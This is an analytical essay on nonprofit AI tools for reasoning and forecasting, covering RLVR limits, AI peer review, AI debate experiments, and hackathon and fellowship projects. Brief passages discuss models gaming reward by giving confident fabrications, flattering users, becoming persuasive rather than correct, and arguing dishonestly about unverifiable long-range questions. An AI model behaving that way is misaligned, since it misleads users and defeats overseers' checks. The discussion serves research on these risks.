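Fact-checking was therefore unpopular as well as unprofitable. Unpopular work may lack money for a few years and then attract plenty when politics changes. Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, told Tobitt that foundations had been nervous after President Trump's second term began, but many had since become more willing to give. A charity that enters such a field during a bad period may struggle to find donors and then face much richer competitors once the field recovers.

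Other work stays undone because nobody has noticed that people would pay for it. 80,000 Hours points out that the market does not build every profitable technology immediately. A charity can get such a product built sooner, but companies will see from its success that there is money to be made. Alexander complained in a draft of his article that prediction markets cannot easily answer questions about what a decision would cause. He sent the draft to FutureSearch, which added a feature for such questions before he published the article. A charity that had planned to spend a year building that feature would have been made redundant within weeks, though it might have achieved as much by emailing FutureSearch about the problem.

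Many civic groups want a free list of local officials. It can help anybody who needs to contact a councillor, and users already know that they want it. Companies sell the same data, but have little reason to give it to people who cannot pay. This gap can stay open for years, regardless of politics and even if companies notice it.

A builder can often tell these cases apart by asking what would happen if a company copied the project. If the company would make money, the work was overlooked and will probably attract competitors. If it would mainly draw political attacks, the work is unpopular, and its prospects depend on how long the hostility lasts. If it would lose money, competitors are likely to stay away unless a developer offers the service free for its own reasons, as Google did for a decade.

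Better general models also make unprofitable work cheaper. Suppose researchers spend $500,000 a year collecting the names of every local official in the United States, and AI agents that read government websites cut this to $50,000. The list would still earn nothing, but one foundation or a few hundred donors could now support it. Most of the $50,000 would pay people to call town clerks about vacancies and correct the agents' mistakes.

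## Questions whose answers cannot be checked soon

Anyone can check a list of local officials by calling the town clerk, but there is no such check for whether a moral theory is right, whether a national strategy will look wise in 2050, or whether a new concept makes a problem clearer. Some authors expect general models to improve slowly on these questions because developers have no answers to train them on. If they are right, a tool that helps with such questions could stay ahead of general models for years.

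### How developers train on checkable answers

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a problem, and a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code. The program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model learns from these rewards much as the forecasting models described earlier did. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can run enormous numbers of them.

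An essay or a piece of advice has no known answer to compare it with, so developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model (a reward model) to predict them, and use its scores as the reward. Even scientific discovery may lack a quick check like the one for code. Dwarkesh points out in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* that it is surprisingly hard to say how people recognise scientific progress.

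In April 2025, the writer Andriy Burkov told founders whose ideas lay outside mathematics, logic, code and factual questions to start building their own datasets, because better general models would "no longer be a threat" to them (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues tested how far the benefits of checkable answers spread. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts. Another model then judged whether each copy's replies to open-ended requests were better than an early GPT-4's.

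| Training | Maths problems solved | Open-ended replies preferred to GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 26.5% |
| Maths problems with a checking program | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Open-ended requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 79.4% |

Training on maths problems more than doubled the share of preferred replies, so the benefits clearly spread beyond maths. But they levelled off, since a published model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects reached only 65.0%. Training with the reward model raised the small model's share much further, so developers can still train models without known answers. However, the last column shows only which reply the judge preferred, and a preferred reply may be false.

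Training on checkable answers may also do harm. A model that guesses with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while one that says it does not know gets nothing. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a largely conjectural essay, argues that this could teach models to give definite answers to unsettled questions. It reports that OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. The essay suggests that a version saved partway through training might be better at philosophy than the finished model. Only frontier developers have such versions of their best models, so a charity would need their help to test this.

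### Whether general reasoning will improve anyway

Two readers disagreed about this in comments on a Forethought essay about how AI could change what people believe. One wrote that AI already thinks faster and more cheaply than people and knows more than any of them, yet has been surprisingly unhelpful outside areas such as coding and mathematics. This reader could not trust a model to judge the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field, had seen almost no improvement, and expected philosophy, long-range strategy and even economics to keep lagging. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* attributes much the same position to the writer Wei Dai.

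The other reader expected general reasoning to improve because models are getting better at metacognition, which means noticing and correcting faults in one's own thinking. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* expands on this, arguing that people also produce convincing nonsense ("slop") but have habits for catching it, and that models with similar habits would make fewer mistakes and flatter users less. But a model could learn to catch its mistakes and still flatter people if flattery earned it rewards in training.

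The disagreement matters to builders because careful self-checking may be a general skill. If it is, general models will get better at philosophy without any philosophical answers to train on, and a specialised tool will lose its lead there too.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) gives some support to the more optimistic reader. The dataset contains 287 positions and 763 critiques written by people, according to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used it to test other models. A person rated each critique on seven qualities, such as strength, correctness and clarity, and models were scored on how closely their ratings matched that person's. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, as when GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 3. General models were therefore improving at a task that no program can check, although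 some of the improvement may have come from getting better at predicting a philosopher's tastes.

Models did worse when they had to produce arguments. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), a model defines a concept, looks for a case that the definition gets wrong, repairs the definition and starts again. This was hard even for the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, and five human experts judged many of the models' counterexamples invalid. Claude also rejected many of them when used as a judge, which suggests that better self-checking could remove some of these errors. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

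### Tools that learn to persuade

Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for a powerful tool that leads people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. In its 2026 essay on automated development, Forethought considers this danger greatest in conceptual research, because people are bad at judging such work right away. A tool trained on what people find helpful may therefore learn to be persuasive rather than right.

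Suppose people compare two answers about whether an AI system is conscious. One explains that the evidence is unclear, and the other makes a tidy, confident case. If people prefer the confident answer 60% of the time, training on those preferences will make the tool more confident whether or not the case is sound. Forethought's example of what could go wrong is humanity handing the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreating ones that deserve moral concern.

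Replacing the people with an AI judge may not solve the problem, because the tool would learn to give whatever answers the judge already accepts. If each generation of AI trains the next, small errors could also grow. Forethought suggests looking to self-play, in which a model improves by working with or against copies of itself. People would need good reason to think that the form of self-play used leads towards the truth, and Forethought admits that it has no clear picture of the solution.

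### AI reviews of research papers

The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had a general model with search and coding tools review the submitted papers in under a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors, reviewers and organisers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, in a survey with 5,834 responses. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how often the AI was right.

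In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists individually rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three general models that could read each paper's files and search the web.

| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Criticisms judged correct, significant and well supported |
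|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Each paper's weakest human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewers but raised more significant points. The comparison may favour the AI reviewers, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged about nine and so probably included more minor ones. When two scientists rated the significance of the same criticism on a three-point scale, they agreed only 60% of the time.

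These results are a partial answer for the reader who wanted a verdict on an unfamiliar paper. If GPT-5.2's mistakes are independent, at least one criticism will be wrong in about 45% of its reviews that contain four, compared with 27% for the best human reviewers. An expert can ignore the wrong criticism, but a reader new to the field can't tell which one it is. An overall rating can also be misleading. In The Unjournal's pilot, human experts placed a paper on forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, and GPT-5 Pro placed it at the 87th.

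Asking several models helps less than asking several people. Kim and colleagues found that two criticisms from different models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two criticisms from different people.

The three models in the study are no longer the newest. Kim and colleagues built an automatic benchmark from the scientists' ratings, on which the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 41.4%. These scores measure something different from the percentages in the table, so they do not show whether AI reviews have improved. But the study shows that general models can match good experts on part of a task whose results cannot be checked quickly.

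### Debates between AI systems

In AI debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides between them. Researchers hope that one debater will expose the other's false arguments, so that the judge can reach the truth without knowing the subject.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested AI debate on disputed claims about COVID-19. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, more often than people who heard from a single AI adviser. AI judges that role-played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

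A later experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had less clear results. The researchers asked 507 people about little-known facts in science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant read one exchange, in which every debater was a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and had three turns of up to 100 words.

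Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group improved more, but it started lower and finished only 9 points ahead. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so that final gap could be due to chance. A weighted vote among several people who had read the debate was more accurate, at 65.3%.

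Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models were far more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so someone who wanted to know about supersonic aircraft would have done better to ask GPT-5.2 than to judge a debate. Debate is meant for questions that no model can reliably answer, but researchers can test it only on questions with known answers.

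### Short forecasts as a laboratory

Lukas Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought proposes using short-term forecasts to learn how to judge AI's reasoning about events many years away. People and AI systems would forecast events one to twelve months away, using different kinds of argument. For example, one group might compare each event with similar past cases, and another might break it into steps. Once the outcomes were known, researchers would see which arguments had led people to the truth.

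Finnveden wanted the lessons to be simple enough for people to understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly". A 100,000-word prompt that worked for unknown reasons would not help, because nobody could tell whether it would still work on longer-term questions. A second set of experiments would have AI systems give subtly misleading advice. If people fell for it, researchers should assume that an AI system with bad intentions could also mislead people about the distant future.

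This work should remain fairly useful as general models improve, because it depends on human participants and on waiting for outcomes. Researchers can keep recent news out of an AI system's training data, but they can't make people forget it, so Finnveden thought that experiments with people might have to start soon.

However, a method that works over one year may fail over thirty. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance each year, and a careless method estimates 0.5%. The true chance of at least one disaster in thirty years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, while the careless method gives about 14%. On a one-year question, the careless method's Brier score would be worse by only 0.0002 on average. Researchers would need about 2,700 independent questions of this kind to detect the difference, according to the earlier formula for track records.

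A real tournament had a similar problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made forecasts in 2022 about risks such as AI and nuclear war. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so their accuracy did not help show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Simple rules such as extending past trends also did well, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A laboratory that learned to trust such rules could be badly wrong about a period of rapid change.

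What people learn about one subject may not carry over even to a similar one. Carro and colleagues tested some people on a different question about the same general topic as the debate they had read. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a change that could be due to chance. An AI system might also argue honestly about next month's events but dishonestly about the distant future, if it recognises that nobody can check what it says. Ethical questions are harder still, because no future event will show which moral theory was right.

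Finnveden's other proposal, to train models only on old text, now has an early example. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on text written up to that year, and suggests asking it about later events. Researchers could use such a model to learn which kinds of reasoning work for an AI system over decades, but not which kinds mislead people today.

### Finding out whether the tool works

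Suppose a charity builds an ethics adviser for officials. After five years, its users are grateful, but nobody knows whether its advice is better than a general model's. The lack of clear answers slows the general model's progress, but it also prevents the charity from measuring whether its own tool is better. Its staff could even be making the tool worse without knowing it. If they rely on user satisfaction instead, they risk rewarding advice that is persuasive but not good.

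The charity can test parts of the work. It could insert errors into sound arguments and count how many the tool finds, or have experts compare the tool's advice with a general model's without knowing which is which. These tests are slow and expensive. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists spent 469 hours on 82 papers, and the charity would have to repeat such a study whenever an important new model appeared.

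A good test would also weaken the charity's protection against stronger general models. If expert ratings reliably identify sound ethical arguments, a developer can train a reward model on them and use it to improve its general model, which might then catch up with the charity's tool. The public could still gain, as with the expert health rulings that a developer might buy, and the test may be worth more than the tool. If the charity keeps some of its rated arguments secret, it can check whether developers' next models give sounder advice or only more convincing advice.

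## The case for projects that will be overtaken

A charity that publishes a good test of ethical advice may help a developer train the general model that overtakes the charity's own tool. That is a failure only if the charity cared more about its tool than about the advice people get. A builder who works for the public good can likewise accept that any project will be useless in two years, as long as it does enough good before then or leads to something better.

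There are four main arguments for projects that will be overtaken. A short lead may come at a critical time, early work may make later work better, a demonstration may persuade powerful people to act, and a team inside an AI developer may get its ideas into a product that millions use.

### A short lead at the right time

Forethought argued in 2025 that speeding up an application can be vital even if the advantage soon disappears, provided the application strengthens an ability that people need to get through a major challenge. In the earlier formula for the value of a lead, this gives one month a very large weight. The argument assumes that some months matter far more than others, that people will already be using the tool when those months arrive, and that general models will not have caught up with it by then.

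The main objection is that nobody knows which months will be critical. If a decisive month is equally likely to be any of the next 36, a tool with a four-month lead has a one in nine chance of being ahead when that month comes. A team could raise the chance to two thirds by releasing a new tool every six months, each with a four-month lead. But that would take six tools, so the chance per pound spent would not rise unless the later tools were cheaper than the first.

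Some important dates are known in advance. The outside tests of chatbots before the US midterms had to be accurate for only a few weeks, and the testers knew when those weeks would be. A crisis caused by AI would probably come with less warning.

Forethought recommends aiming for benefits that arrive soon, because the near future is easier to predict and the underlying methods will have changed less. That advice is hard to combine with Lukas Finnveden's main priority in the August 2024 essay for Forethought, the tools people will use when AI can automate almost all economically useful work. A builder who expects this in five years cannot prepare for it with a tool that will stay ahead of general models for only four months. General models may also be improving faster by then, which would shorten every lead. A tool built today matters for that period mainly through whatever remains useful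 after general models overtake it.

### Work that later work builds on

An early advantage may grow, at least for a while, if each version of a tool helps its builders make the next. Forethought expects this kind of compounding to be temporary. How much it adds depends on how much of the advantage passes from one generation of tools to the next:

total advantage = L ÷ (1 − k)

L is the first tool's lead, and k is the share of each generation's lead that the next one keeps. If L is 10 points and k is one half, the leads are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20. If k is nine tenths, they add up to 100. If k is zero, the total is the original 10.

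Data, such as the resolved questions and expert rulings described earlier, can carry over from a project that is overtaken, and so can skills. Finnveden thought that people who worked on a short-lived project might be able to use what they learned to improve later models faster, but he still considered improvements that last for years better than ones that last for months.

Some skills will keep their value longer than others. In March 2025, Manifund and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, held a one-day hackathon. According to the opening speeches in Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit told participants that they could paste a project description into Cursor, an AI coding program, type "please continue" five times and have a working demo. Practice at writing such software may therefore soon be worth little. Stuhlmüller thought it was harder to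 find evidence that a tool improves people's thinking and isn't "just being a fun UI with knobs to play with". A team that learns to find such evidence can use that skill on its next tool, whichever model the tool runs on.

Early work can also attract investment to a particular way of building AI. Forethought notes that one generation's application sometimes becomes the foundation for the next. For example, a team that gets impressive results from systems that record the source of each claim might persuade others to build on such systems. But which approach wins may be largely inevitable, and competing with rich developers over it would be very expensive. Forethought suggests that a more realistic goal may be to ensure promising early approaches get enough money for a serious trial.

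The main objection to compounding is that k may be close to zero. Companies may do less because a charity is already doing the work, and cheaper automation may later let anyone reproduce that work in an afternoon. The people who gained the skills may also leave to use them elsewhere, such as at a hedge fund.

### Showing others what is possible

Finnveden distinguished between direct and indirect ways to make AI more useful for reasoning. Direct projects try to improve the tools that people will eventually rely on, while indirect projects produce a demonstration, test or argument showing that powerful tools are coming, so that others invest and prepare. For example, governments that saw an early forecasting system might worry that AI companies will soon be much better informed than everyone else. They might demand more openness from the companies or learn to check AI's methods themselves.

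Indirect projects are much easier to carry out. Their builders can quickly measure whether a demonstration works. The method does not have to suit later models, and it does not matter if a richer organisation eventually outcompetes the team, because the demonstration can still "wake people up".

This works only if the demonstration shows people something they do not already expect, changes their minds, and leads them to do something they would not have done soon anyway. Finnveden doubted that it would change their minds. People may judge AI by how clever a chatbot seems, by its results on other tests or by how quickly AI is changing the world, and a forecasting demonstration might add little to those impressions. He was only "somewhat" in favour of the indirect approach. He preferred its most influential forms, such as making sure that good forecasting benchmarks always exist and getting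 forecasting services to important users as soon as they work, or even before.

Since then, xAI and Google DeepMind have entered their own systems in ForecastBench, so a public test can attract developers. It is harder to say whether the test changed their plans, because general models improved at almost everything over those two years and the developers may have expected them to get good at forecasting anyway.

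Simple arithmetic can make almost any demonstration look worthwhile. A tool with 50,000 users for a year provides 600,000 months of use. A demonstration that led a developer to add the same feature three months sooner, for 100 million users, would provide 300 million months. The demonstration therefore needs only a 1 in 500 chance of success to match the tool, and no one can tell a 1 in 500 chance from no chance. A builder who relies on this argument should at least be able to say who needs persuading and what they would do differently.

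### Working inside a developer

A team at a frontier developer can put its ideas into the company's general model or the products around it, so it does not have to compete with that model for users. Finnveden gave a further reason for starting such teams early. Developers may one day have much stronger models than anyone outside can use, which would make outside tools uncompetitive. He wanted people inside the companies to be working on forecasting and similar tools by then, because otherwise a company might use its best models almost entirely for technical research.

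This argument assumes that the company will let the team continue and will release what it makes. Finnveden worried mainly that the models of 2024 might not be good enough to help much, or might need a lot of tedious work that would not carry over to later models.

For checking and rating, the most important objection is that insiders give up their independence. A team inside an AI company could still improve its chatbot's forecasts, since outsiders can score them, but it could not credibly publish a ranking of that chatbot against competitors'. Anthropic partly avoided this problem with Petri by developing the tool in-house and then giving it to a nonprofit.

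Finnveden also suggested a compromise in which a team stays outside a developer but regularly asks its staff what they need. If the team later becomes uncompetitive, those staff may start similar work themselves or give the team special access to the developer's models. The team keeps its independence until then, but it has no guarantee that anyone at the developer will take over the work.

### The nine hackathon projects

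The March 2025 hackathon is a good example of building something without trying to make it last. Austin Chen of Manifund told participants not to worry about whether a project would make money or even "live past the end of the day". About 40 people attended, and they had eight hours to build. The organisers judged nine projects and divided $10,000 among three winners.

| Project | What it did | What its makers had at the event or soon after |
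|---|---|---|
| Question Generator | Wrote forecasting questions about the news page a user was reading | Browser extension |
| Symphronesis (winner) | Highlighted passages that commenters disputed on the forum LessWrong | Working tool, public code |
| Manifund Eval | Screened Manifund's projects for ones worth funding | Online demo |
| Detecting Fraudulent Research (winner) | Looked for errors serious enough to justify retracting a paper | Online demo, public code |
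| Artificial Collective Intelligence | Used simulated participants to look for consensus | No working demo on the day |
| Thought Logger and Cyborg Extension | Recorded the user's typing and suggested predictions about current projects | Private tools, available on request |
| Double-cruxes in "The Conversation" | Looked for the points on which two New York Times columnists' disagreements turned | Slides |
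| Less flattering GPT-4.5 | Told the model to push back against the user | Published prompt |
| Squaretable (winner) | Scored a user's options in a table of weighted factors | Demo |

Most of these projects consisted of prompts and an interface, which general models or competitors can easily replace. Thought Logger was the clearest exception because it gave the model information about the user that the model could not get elsewhere.

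For three other tools, the doubts were about the quality of the AI's answers. Chen was not sure that Question Generator's questions or Manifund Eval's scores were any good, and Squaretable's maker seemed unimpressed by the model's results. A better model would improve all three tools but would also make them easier for someone else to build.

The organisers named an "unclear path to deployment" among the hackathon's weaknesses. They had also hoped to find more new people and bring new skills into the field, but two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit.

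A search for later releases, users and funding covered three of the nine projects: the fraud detector, Symphronesis and Thought Logger. It did not show whether any is still in use. Nobody has checked the other six for this comparison, and they may be active, part of another product or abandoned.

The fraud detector at least reached people outside the event. One early user gave it a paper dated December 2024, and it scored the paper 90% for retraction because it treated the date as being in the future. Its builders could probably have fixed that mistake by giving the model the current date. There was some interest in adding the detector to Elicit's product, which would have made it an absorbed project, but it is unclear whether this happened.

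### Two projects backed by the Future of Life Foundation

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new organisations, gave builders more time. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for twelve weeks from July to October 2025 and offered each fellow a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000. Fellows were to present their work to possible funders at the end, and FLF hoped that some projects would grow into organisations. The 30 fellows produced more than 25 projects. If every fellow received a stipend in that range, the stipends alone cost $750,000 to $1.5 million.

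In an undated reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, one of the organisers wrote that people were continuing with several of the projects, in several cases with FLF's support. The organiser did not name the projects and was unsure whether there would be more fellowships. FLF kept investing in the field in 2026, setting aside roughly $200,000 for a competition with entries due by 19 July. It also described a longer-term plan for tools that show where knowledge comes from and how people have assessed it.

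Two of the projects that FLF supported in 2025 can be followed a little further. They were chosen because their makers wrote about them publicly, and such projects are probably more successful than most.

One is Deep Future, an AI agent for scenario planning, which means imagining several possible futures and looking for plans that would work in most of them. Squishy Computer's *Deep Future* says the agent helps a user choose a question, lists the forces driving change, examines how they interact and recommends strategies. The agent's maker says it does several days' analysis in 15 minutes, though not as well as an experienced human facilitator. A couple of months into the work, the project had early prototypes, a few "founding partners" and a waiting list.

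Deep Future relies partly on a library of prompts adapted from established planning methods, and a stronger general model may not need those prompts. Its maker also wants agents to watch continuously for early signs that a particular scenario is coming true. A dated record of those signs would be harder for a latecomer to reproduce. Of the four selection rules, the project comes closest to meeting the one about serving a few people whose decisions matter, but its maker does not say who the partners are or what they decide.

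The other project is a bot that writes community notes for X. Nathan Young, writing as nathanpmyoung, in *World's First AI Community Note*, explains how the bot works:

- It receives posts for which enough users have requested a note.
- A search model from Perplexity looks for relevant articles and summarises them.
- Claude Sonnet 4 writes a note with a link.
- The program opens the link, and Claude checks that the page supports the note.
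- Claude then rejects notes on sarcastic posts, notes that only deny that something happened, and trivial corrections.
- People vote on whether X should show the note.

One of the bot's notes became the first AI-written note to win approval. People saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks, although Young called the bot "mediocre" and X was sending it only a small fraction of the eligible posts. FLF and the donor Jaan Tallinn paid for the work, and Young planned to raise money for an organisation to continue it.

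Young's bot fits the rule about work that earns little. It also partly fits the rule about track records, because voters judge every note in public. The bot is less independent than it looks, because X decides how many notes it may submit and it runs on other companies' models.

### How quickly others caught up

Being first gave Young only a brief advantage. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 93 AI-written notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. By late March, 24 AI accounts had written notes, and X had shown 18.0% of those notes, compared with 8.9% of the notes people wrote. The seven busiest accounts all did well, and more than 86% of their notes that got enough votes for a clear verdict got a favourable one. If one of these accounts had stopped, the others could probably have done much of its work, except in languages or subjects that only it covered.

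X then started doing similar work itself. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that in February X introduced notes that xAI's model Grok drafts and users improve. This did not quickly drive out the independent bots. According to Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that X displayed during the first three weeks of May, and a small number of hobbyists and researchers run such bots. Most are anonymous, so it is unclear whether Young is one of them.

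This history weakly supports three of the four arguments. Young's bot was useful while there were few others, though nothing suggests that those weeks were critical. Young published the code, and later builders may have learned from it. The votes on the bot's notes could help train better bots, but X publishes that data, so every competitor can use it.

The first approved note came too late to persuade X to admit AI writers, because X had already done so in July 2025. It may have encouraged other people to build bots. Somebody else would probably have had a note approved soon afterwards, since 24 accounts were active within seven months.

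### What eleven projects can show

Two of the eleven projects were active when their makers last described them, but nothing confirms that either was still active in December 2026. The later history of the other nine is unknown, because the search was inconclusive for three and did not cover six. None of the eleven is known to have stopped, changed its purpose or become part of another product, and there is no evidence that a better general model replaced any of them. The makers wrote their accounts at launch or soon after, so the accounts don't show what happened later. A project can also end for reasons unrelated to better models, such as its builder getting another job.

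The sample shows that a small team can reach hundreds of thousands of people with an epistemic tool within weeks of launching it. It cannot show whether projects that follow the four rules last longer, and even a complete history of both programmes would include too few projects to settle that. If following a rule doubled the share of projects that survive from 30% to 60%, researchers would need about 42 projects that followed it and 42 that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hackathon and the fellowship together produced about 35 projects.

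If the arguments for short-lived projects are right, survival is also the wrong measure of success. A fellow who abandoned a prototype but used what they learned from it to build a better tool for a ministry would be more clearly a success than one whose tool still has ten users. To test these arguments, FLF would have to follow its 30 fellows as well as their projects, and ask the people who saw the demonstrations what they did next.
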